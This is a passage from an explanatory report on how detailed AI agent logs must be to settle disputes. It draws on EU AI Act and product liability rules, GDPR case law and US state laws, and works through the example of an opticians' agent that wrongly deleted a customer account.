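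Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption covers a whole type once one unit is on the market, so a provider that sells its first copy in November 2027 can keep selling the same design without logs that meet Article 12. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. It is unclear how much the exemption will matter for agents, because their suppliers often replace the model, and a new model may count as a significant design change.

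The postponement also affects the right to an explanation. A paper on the original proposal from the Council of the European Union points out that no system counts as high-risk until the classification rules in Article 6 apply. The right, set out in Article 86, depends on that classification, so people probably won't be able to use it before December 2027.

### When an agent falls outside these duties

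Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its intended purpose. Article 3(12), included in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines this as the use that the provider intends, as specified in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. Removing duplicates from an optician's customer database is not an Annex III use, even if the agent doing it can delete records or runs on a powerful model.

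A general office agent can become high-risk when someone uses it for a new purpose. CMS (2026) describes a recruiting team that uses Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, to build an agent that scores, ranks and shortlists candidates. The team's company may then become the provider of a high-risk system and take on the provider's logging duties. A recruiter who pastes 50 CVs into a general assistant and asks for the best five might have the same effect without noticing, and the only record might be whatever the assistant's supplier keeps.

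Some Annex III systems are exempt because they pose no significant risk, such as those that perform only a narrow procedural task. The provider must document its reasons and register the system in an EU database. Both records are general, and there is no duty to log. The European Commission published draft guidelines on classification on 19 May 2026, according to Mayer Brown (2026).

Cars are outside Article 12 because they have their own safety legislation. The 2026 regulation moved machinery outside it too, but the Commission must add corresponding requirements, including on logs, to the machinery rules by August 2028.

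The regulation also gave the Commission's AI Office the power to order companies to retain data and documents that it needs to check compliance. This power covers systems whose developer also makes the underlying general-purpose model, as OpenAI does for ChatGPT, and systems built into very large online platforms. An order could preserve logs that a company would otherwise delete, but the Office would usually issue one only after it had some reason to investigate. The Office may use what it collects only for the purposes of the AI Act, so a person seeking compensation would have to get the logs another way.

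### Two logging standards

Providers will probably rely on technical standards to decide what to log. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, explains how prEN 18229-1, a draft European standard for the AI Act, builds on ISO/IEC 24970, the international standard on AI system logging. Once the European standard is final and the EU has formally recognised it, a system that follows it can be presumed to comply with Article 12.

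The European standard is unfinished. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) is a draft for comment, dated May 2026, and carries a warning that it "is not a European Standard". BSI's *BS EN 18229-1 AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) is marked "Published: 28 May 2026", but the label refers to the British edition of the draft.

ISO has probably published ISO/IEC 24970, which was a final draft in June. The German standards institute DIN now cites it on its project page *Artificial intelligence* as "ISO/IEC 24970:2026", the usual form for a published standard, although StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* still lists it as a final draft. The European version on DIN's page is still a draft.

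VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025) summarises an earlier draft of the international standard. Under this draft, routine operation, automated monitoring and human intervention can each trigger a log entry. The draft is most specific about errors, for which the log should include the error code, severity, failed operation, any retries and recovery steps. The log should also include time stamps, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user identifiers. The provider can choose the log's format.

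Such a log would work well for a failure that the software detects, but at the opticians every tool call succeeded. A log of routine operation would probably contain the deletion, but VDE's summary doesn't mention the text the model received.

The European draft has sections on events that help analyse hazardous situations, reveal substantial modifications or support monitoring. Providers are to choose these events through risk management. The log's quality will therefore depend on whether the provider foresaw the kind of mistake that later led to a dispute.

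### What one person may learn about a decision

A log helps an affected person only if they can get the relevant part of it. The European Commission's *Article 86* lets a person ask a deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. This applies only if the system is used for a purpose listed in Annex III, other than critical infrastructure, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

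This right entitles people to an explanation but not to the log itself. Suppose the claimant whose income of 520 was recorded as 5,200 asks why the office refused her rent subsidy. The office could honestly answer, "Your income is above the limit," but she would be able to see the mistake if it said, "We recorded an income of 5,200." The consumer organisation BEUC (2026) argues that explanations must enable people to challenge a decision effectively, and by that standard the office should give her the figure.

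A deployer may have no record of who reviewed a decision. IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, warns that teams often offer an organisational chart as proof of human oversight. It wants teams to be able to name the reviewer and to record what happens when the system behaves abnormally.

AlgoSoc expects Article 86 to have limited practical effect, partly because the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already contains an equivalent right. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not provide the same right. It could still matter when an official uses a system's output to make the final decision, because the GDPR right covers decisions based solely on automated processing.

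In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on the GDPR right in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment rated her creditworthiness too low. She wanted to know how Dun & Bradstreet had arrived at that rating.

The Court held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data, in a form she could understand. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. It might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs both sides' interests.

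Under this ruling, people can obtain evidence about the second case question and some of the fourth. If a company tells the customer that she would have been accepted with a different address, she can check which address it used. To give a reliable answer, the company needs the original inputs and the version of the model that scored her. A company without a log may struggle to comply, although the judgment does not prescribe one.

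Drivers for Uber and Ola, a rival taxi app, used the same right in the Netherlands. Uber had closed several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud and argued that its staff had reviewed the closures. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found the human involvement little more than symbolic, treated the decisions as automated, and ordered Uber to explain them. It also ordered Ola to explain automated decisions such as the fraud scores it gave its drivers. As with Cigna's refusals, a detailed record of the human review would have been the best evidence of whether it was genuine.

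People who win such a case may still not get a useful answer. In October 2023, the District Court of Amsterdam found that Uber had not given two of the drivers enough information and owed them €584,000 in penalties.

Losing a customer account may not be a significant enough effect, so the daughter at the opticians would probably have to use a more basic GDPR right, which lets anyone ask a company for a copy of the personal data it holds about them. The trace contains her surname and address. The company normally has a month to reply, and many model providers keep their own copy of the trace for only about that long.

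This route may become narrower. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes the wider package of reforms that the Commission proposed in November 2025. The package's changes to the GDPR were still under negotiation in August 2026. One of them would let companies refuse access requests that abuse the right for purposes other than data protection. Companies might use it to refuse requests from people collecting evidence for a lawsuit.

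### Product liability and the incentive to keep logs

Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), a missing log can cost a manufacturer money, although the directive does not require anyone to keep one. Member states must apply it to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault.

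The injured person must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. Under Article 9, someone who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court has to protect trade secrets. The court can also require the manufacturer to present the evidence in an easily understood form, which would help if the evidence were a trace of several thousand entries.

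If the manufacturer does not disclose the evidence, Article 10 requires the court to presume that the product was defective. The claimant must still prove that the defect caused the damage, but the court must presume this too if the product is defective and the damage is of a kind typical of the defect. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove the defect, the causal link or both, the court must presume whichever of them the claimant shows to be likely. The manufacturer can rebut each of these presumptions.

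| What the manufacturer did | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| Kept the log and disclosed it | The log can support either side |
| Kept the log and withheld it | The court presumes a defect |
| Deleted the log before the dispute | Non-disclosure may not trigger the presumption, but the manufacturer lacks evidence for its defence |
| Never made a log | The same |

The last two rows show a weakness, because Article 9 covers only evidence that the manufacturer has. A company that expects its logs to be used against it may still prefer to keep them for a short time. The complexity presumption makes short retention less advantageous, since a court may decide that a case is excessively difficult to prove because no record exists. A manufacturer whose product usually works has more reason to keep logs, which are often the only way to show that the fault lay elsewhere. Claimants generally have three years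 from when they know of the damage, the defect and the manufacturer's identity, so a log kept for only six months may be deleted long before they bring a claim.

Under the directive, Tesla's negligent search for the snapshot in the Benavides case could have been enough to trigger the presumption, which does not depend on intent. The plaintiffs would still have needed to show that Tesla had the file.

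Many of the disputes in the earlier case reports would fall outside the directive. It compensates individuals for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage, and loss of data not used for professional purposes. It does not cover purely financial losses such as Jake Moffatt's airfare or a refused benefit. The daughter's account was part of the opticians' business records, so its deletion alone would probably not qualify either. For such losses, claimants rely on other laws and on each country's rules of evidence.

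### California and New York

The two US state laws on frontier AI mainly require general documents and incident reports. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a transparency report with each new frontier model. The largest developers must also publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. These documents resemble system cards, and the law does not require developers to keep a trace of each run.

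Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Minor incidents, such as the deletion of a customer account, do not qualify. The report to the Office gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The state could learn from this that something serious had happened, but the report need not include the instructions, inputs or tool calls that would explain why.

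New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, is similar and sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents. Under both laws, an official would usually have to ask for the underlying logs separately, and might find that nobody had kept them.

California's rules on automated decisions are more useful to an individual. Businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions, such as those on loans, housing, jobs or healthcare, must comply with new duties under the state's privacy regulations by 1 January 2027. A person can ask what logic produced their result and how the business used that result in its decision. The answer may include the specific output and the parameters behind it. The rules apply only where the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, so a business with a record of genuine human review may be exempt.

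The strictest retention rule is in California's employment regulations, which have applied since October 2025. Employers must keep data from automated decision systems, including data about individual applicants and the results, for four years, eight times the AI Act's six-month minimum. The rule covers the system's inputs and outputs but does not specify a record of the steps between them, so a rejected applicant could still be unable to identify the faulty step.

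## How much detail agent logs need

California's employment rule covers inputs and outputs, which would only partly answer the question from the daughter at the opticians. The log for an agent that can delete records needs to include everything its model and tools received and returned, the versions, settings and approvals in force, and the origin of each piece of information. Someone other than the agent's operator should also hold an independent record of the deletions. The five levels below are a synthesis of the earlier cases, experiments and proposals, not an existing standard. Each level adds to the one before.

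### The deleted account at five levels

At level 1, the supplier stores only outcomes. The log has a single line for the run, with the time and the message "Success: 1 account deleted", but nothing that identifies the account.

Level 2 adds event metadata, such as tool names, times and whether each call succeeded. An investigator can see a search, a model call and a deletion. The deletion came one second after the model's decision, so a person is very unlikely to have reviewed the decision first. But nothing in the metadata points to a mistake, and Zhu and Pu's tests suggest that investigators couldn't trace a mistake to its origin even if they knew about it.

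Level 3 adds the content of every model input and output, the arguments of every tool call, and the results as the tool returned them. The investigator can compare the search result with the next model input and see that the first names and dates of birth are missing from the input. The log also includes the wording of the system prompt, which is part of the input. Nian and colleagues distinguish logs that list an action from logs that let a reader reconstruct it. A log that lists every database call but omits the queries and the returned data has perfect coverage but is almost useless in a dispute.

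Level 4 adds versions, settings, provenance and approvals. Suppose these records show that a technician at the supplier set approvals to automatic in January, and that a new version of the harness began shortening search results in March. The January entry identifies who removed the human check, and the March entry gives the date from which other customers' accounts may have been at risk.

Level 5 adds an independent record, which here means the database's own log of deletions and a record of approval settings that the supplier's staff cannot edit. This doesn't help answer any further questions, but it provides a check on the supplier's own log. The supplier may have to pay for the mistake, and it could have altered that log or left something out.

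| Case question | Level 1: outcomes | Level 2: metadata | Level 3: content | Level 4: versions, settings, provenance, approvals | Level 5: independent record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What did the system do? | Deleted an account | Searched, then deleted | Deleted account 4982 | As level 3 | The database confirms it |
| What information did it have? | No | No | Yes | Yes, with its origin | Confirmed if the model provider kept a copy |
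| Which version, instructions and settings were in force? | No | Perhaps a model name | Instructions only | Yes | Confirmed if the provider logged them |
| Which step introduced the error? | No | No | Narrowed to a few | Often, with replay | As level 4 |
| Who authorised or reviewed the action? | No | No | The manager's request | Yes, including who changed the setting | The settings record confirms it |

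The fourth question remains the hardest to answer, since readers of the TraceElephant failures missed most of the decisive steps even with the full record. At level 4, the log also contains what an engineer needs to replay the run.

Not every agent needs level 5 logs. If a chatbot only answers questions about a company's published policies, nobody has to authorise an action, and level 3 logs would easily have settled Jake Moffatt's claim. An independent record is most useful when an agent deletes, sends or publishes something or makes a payment, and it needs to cover only those actions.

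### The fields and the reason for each

| Field | Reason |
|---|---|
| Identifiers for the run, the step and the step that caused it | Connect a deletion to the search that led to it |
| Start and finish of every call | Separate an attempt from a completed action |
| The person who made the request, and the client program that acted | A person and an agent may share an account |
| Full text of each model input | Shows what information the model had |
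| Full model output, including calls the harness rejected | Reveals attempts that had no effect |
| Tool arguments and the result before any shortening | Show what the harness removed |
| Every shortening or rewriting of the context | Lets a reader rebuild later inputs |
| Source of each passage | Separates the user's instructions from a stranger's email |
| Versions of the model, harness and tools | Connect the run to documentation and known faults |
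| Temperature, seed and other settings | Make replay possible |
| The rule applied, and its version | Lets a reader judge whether the action complied |
| Permissions and credentials, with their scope and dates | Show whether the agent had authority at that moment |
| Approvals and refusals, with the exact action proposed | Show what a person agreed to |
| State of the data before and after | Shows the real outcome and may allow repair |
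| Reasoning text, if available | Suggests what to check, although omissions prove little |
| Fingerprint of the previous entry | Exposes later edits |

Some of these fields are easy to leave out because they seem redundant. One is the client program, which could have explained the fourth email in Zhao's example. *Agentic process evidence* (2026), which proposes a format for session logs, records the end of a tool call as a second event with the same identifier as the event that started it, so a reader can tell whether the call returned a result.

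Recording refusals is as important as recording approvals. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) lists rejected approvals among the events an organisation must always capture. If the manager had refused on Monday to approve the deletion of account 4982, and the agent had deleted it on Tuesday, a log without refusals would show nothing unusual.

*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) explains why permissions need dates and scope. By Janssen's criterion, a log is enough to answer a yes-or-no legal question about an event only if it places the event in the right legal category and contains the relation the answer depends on. For example, whether a person could have stopped the deletion depends on who had the authority to stop it and how much time they had, and a bare list of actions contains neither.

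Janssen predicts that making a log longer without adding categories and relations will help less and less. Janssen has designed an experiment with three panels of experts to test this, but Janssen's report contains no results. The categories seem less important when a log records full content, because a lawyer can recognise a date of birth as personal data. It is much harder to work out later who held which permission at, say, 09:14.

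Current systems are weakest in the same area. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 studies and found that logging systems commonly keep inputs, outputs and running times, but record permissions, reasoning and links between agents less consistently. Only a few combine internal logs with outside observation. Most systems therefore seem to stop around level 3.

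### Where three proposals differ

Ezell and colleagues list the information an incident investigator would find useful. Their table covers activity logs, system documentation and access, and details of the tools, and it shows which kinds of cause each item can reveal. The system prompt can reveal a fault in the system, a user's prompt or a web page can reveal a problem in its surroundings, and reasoning text and the model's actions can point to any kind of cause. Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep the complete text, but their table has no row for a person's approval. At the opticians, a log based on the table would contain the missing first names but might not name the technician who set approvals to automatic.

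*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) has almost the opposite priorities. Its audit trail is a tamper-evident ledger of events in the life of a language model, from the choice of training data to monitoring after release. The ledger records approvals, waivers of normal controls and formal statements about matters such as licensing, each with a named owner, a reason and a scope. It also records changes to a deployed system's configuration, so the technician's change could appear there.

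For individual requests, however, Ojewale and colleagues prefer metadata to raw text. Their trial software stores a hash of each request and response, the response time and, optionally, a short preview. A hash can confirm that a copy from elsewhere is genuine, but nobody can recover the full search result from it. Nian and colleagues also object that the ledger tracks a model's life cycle but has no events for an agent's tool calls, retries and handovers.

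*Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) presents the Decision Event Schema, which is designed for systems such as fraud checks and has one record per decision. Its six groups of fields cover the context, the logic, connections with other systems, the quality of the decision, human overrides, and timing and integrity. Ten fields are compulsory, including one that states whether a person overrode the decision. This field must be filled in even if the answer is no, so that readers don't have to guess what a blank means. If someone did override the decision, the record must also give the original output, the new output and the time, and normally the person and the reason.

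The schema has three record sizes: roughly 200 to 500 bytes, 2 to 5 KB, and 5 to 20 KB. Organisations choose among them according to risk and volume. Low confidence is one suggested trigger for a larger record, but the opticians' agent expressed no doubt, so under that trigger its worst mistake would get the smallest record, which has no inputs. Choosing the size by type of action would avoid this, since every deletion would get a full record.

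The schema also assumes a single bounded decision, but the opticians' error involved a search, a shortened result and a deletion. Solozobov acknowledges this problem in the later paper on agents. The best log for an agent probably combines the full text that Ezell and colleagues ask for, the configuration and approval events from the audit trail, and the schema's override record for each action with lasting effects.

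### The cost of storing the text

Full-text logs take up a lot of space mainly because the model receives the whole conversation again at each call. If a run has 200 calls, the first input is 10,000 tokens long, and each later input is 500 tokens longer than the last, the inputs add up to 200 × 10,000 + 500 × (0 + 1 + … + 199), or 11.95 million tokens. At four bytes a token, that is about 48 MB.

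Most of this is repetition. The new text totals 10,000 + 199 × 500, or 109,500 tokens, which is the length of the last input. That input includes the model's earlier outputs, because the harness adds them to the conversation, so only the final output needs separate storage.

If the harness shortens tool results, storing the originals takes extra space. The last row of the table assumes 200 results of 4,000 tokens each.

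| What the log stores | One run | A million runs a day for six months |
|---|---|---|
| Every input in full | 48 MB | 8.7 petabytes |
| Only the new text in each input | 0.44 MB | 80 terabytes |
| The new text and the original tool results | 3.6 MB | 660 terabytes |

At an assumed price of $20 per terabyte per month, the three archives would cost about $174,000, $1,600 and $13,000 a month, not counting backups and search. An operator with a million runs a day would have little reason to discard the evidence to save $13,000 a month.

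The methods that use less storage only work if a reader can rebuild each input by joining the stored pieces. This is easy as long as the harness only adds text at the end. But long conversations may exceed the model's context window, and harnesses then shorten or rewrite them.

Suppose that after call 100, when the input is 59,500 tokens long, the harness replaces the oldest 50,000 tokens with a 2,000-token summary. The summary omits an instruction not to delete anything without asking, and at call 101 the agent deletes a database. An investigator who reconstructs the input to call 101 by joining the stored pieces gets 60,000 tokens, including the instruction, and blames the model for ignoring it. The model actually received 12,000 tokens without the instruction, so the harness was at fault. Jason Lemkin's dispute with Replit raised the same question of whether the model or the harness was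 at fault.

The harness therefore has to log each time it shortens or rewrites text, including the text it removed, the text it inserted and the version of the rule it followed. It can also store a fingerprint of each complete input just before sending it. At 32 bytes each, 200 fingerprints take up 6.4 KB. If an input rebuilt from the log does not match its fingerprint, the reader knows that the log is missing a change, but not what it was.

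Speed is less of a problem for agents than for the systems Solozobov had in mind, which may make thousands of decisions a second. A service that handles a million agent runs a day, with 200 calls each, would produce about 2,300 records a second. Solozobov estimates, but has not measured, that one process writing a simple hash chain could handle only 3 to 13 full records a second, while a tree of fingerprints could handle at least 15,000. So even a very large operator could keep full records if it chose a suitable way to protect them.

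### Chains of agents at different firms

Suppose the opticians' agent sends pairs of accounts to an agent at a data-cleaning company, which replies "duplicate" or "different". The opticians can log the exact request and reply without the company's help. If the request lacked the first names, they went missing before reaching the company. If the request included them and the reply was still "duplicate", the company's agent made the mistake. A log of what passes between the firms can therefore identify the responsible firm, but not the faulty step inside it.

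*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) includes a checklist for the EU's AI Act that covers whether the log can capture requests to outside components, along with the components' outputs and versions. A log that captures these would be enough for this comparison.

When two firms' agents work on the same task, finding the faulty step requires both firms' logs and a way to connect them. Nian and colleagues describe an agent A that gives a task to agent B, which uses a third party's add-on to call an outside service. If the log contains only B's call, B looks responsible, although A started the task and the add-on determined how B carried it out.

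Solozobov proposes that every agent record the limits of its mandate, such as "may compare accounts but not delete them", and an identifier that links its work to the original request. This does not require a firm to disclose its model's reasoning text. An agent's statement that it respected the limits is weak evidence, so the log should also contain the result of an automatic check.

The main objection, which Solozobov raises too, is that a customer cannot force a commercial provider to keep such logs or hand them over. Ojewale and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the provider gives the customer a signed pointer to an entry in its log, with the model version and fingerprints of the contents. The provider keeps the text private, but if it later shows the entry to an investigator, the fingerprints will reveal any change. The pointer is useless if the provider has deleted the entry,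 so the contract also has to specify how long the provider keeps each entry.

If the logs are gone, the surviving text may still contain some evidence of which agent wrote it. Nian and colleagues describe a method that hides a statistical signal in each agent's choice of words. In tests with four to six agents, it assigned 82% to 87% of the tokens to the right agent. But when the researchers removed all agent identifiers, a measure of attribution to whole agents was only about 22% to 24%. Identifying the agent that wrote a passage also doesn't show what that agent had permission to do.

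### Retention, access and redaction

Providers' default retention periods of about a month suit an agent that looks up opening hours. The log of a deletion should last until the people affected have had a fair chance to notice the deletion. If the opticians' customers come for an eye test every two years, the log should last more than two years. For payments or job applications, it should last at least as long as people can bring a claim.

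One objection is that nobody knows a step's consequences when the harness logs it. The search at 09:14:05 changed nothing, but without a record of it an investigator could not explain the deletion. The most serious action in a run should therefore determine how long the operator keeps the log of the whole run.

Long retention also exposes more people to leaks and surveillance, and it can conflict with a customer's right to have personal data erased. Erasing data from a hash chain is harder, because removing an entry breaks the chain. Solozobov mentions hybrid storage and revoking keys as solutions. The firm keeps the personal text encrypted outside the chain and puts only its hash inside. If the firm destroys the key, the text becomes unreadable, but the chain still passes its checks. This protects the customer but permanently destroys the evidence, so the firm must be able to suspend key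 destruction during a dispute.

Restricting who can read the log reduces the privacy risk without destroying any records. The redacted incident reports that Ezell and colleagues propose are one way to do this, and Ojewale and colleagues want each access logged. But the people with the complaint may not have access. Ezell and colleagues worry that regulators may lack the expertise to analyse such material, and they suggest publishing part of the data or regular summaries so that the public can hold investigators to account. Neither would help the daughter much, because she would need her own expert, or a court-appointed one, who could read the full log.

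Redaction can also remove the facts in dispute. A careful redactor would black out the first names and dates of birth, which would make the father's and daughter's accounts look identical. Consistent placeholders, such as "first name A" and "first name B", would preserve the difference. Ordinary hashes would preserve it too, but they protect short pieces of data poorly. A century has only about 36,500 possible dates of birth, so a computer could hash them all and find the match almost immediately, unless the firm had mixed in a secret value.

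### Proof drills

A firm can test whether its logs are detailed enough before anyone complains. In *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills* (The Regulatory Review, March 2026), Kostakis Bouzoukas proposes a regular exercise in which a team reconstructs one recent case from its records within a set time. The time limit depends on the risk, and Bouzoukas suggests 72 hours as a starting point for some kinds of work. An independent reviewer must be able to follow the resulting file from beginning to end.

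The file has four parts. The first contains the input, the output, the action and any human edits, all with times. The second identifies the system in use at the time, including the model version, instructions, settings and approvals of important changes. The third traces the information that shaped the result to its source. The fourth names the person responsible for review and describes the checks and any later changes. At the opticians, the first part would require level 3, and the second and third would require level 4.

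Under the proposal, a failed drill reveals a weakness that the organisation has to fix before trying again, but it is not proof of wrongdoing. Bouzoukas offers no results from organisations that have tried this. But someone trying to explain a decision from the record has a good chance of noticing the kind of empty or vague answers that passed the format checks in Brandes's tests.

The reviewer should draw the case at random from the database's own list of deletions, and sometimes choose one near the end of the retention period. If the supplier picks the case, it can pick an easy one, and if the reviewer draws it from the agent's log, any deletion the agent failed to log will be left out. A drill at Fujitsu that started from a branch's paper reports could have exposed the missing transactions at Apex Corner years earlier.

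One successful drill is weak evidence about the rest of the log. If 5% of cases lack a usable record, a single random case will miss the problem 95% of the time, and a reviewer would need to check 59 random cases for a 95% chance of finding at least one without a usable record. A program could look for missing entries in thousands of runs, while people examine a few files closely.

An operator can learn from a failed drill which record to keep next time, just as it can from the undecidable verdicts in Zhao's audits. At the opticians, a team reconstructing an earlier deletion would have looked for the full search result and found that the supplier did not keep it. The supplier could then have started to log it, and might have noticed that the agent never saw the first names.
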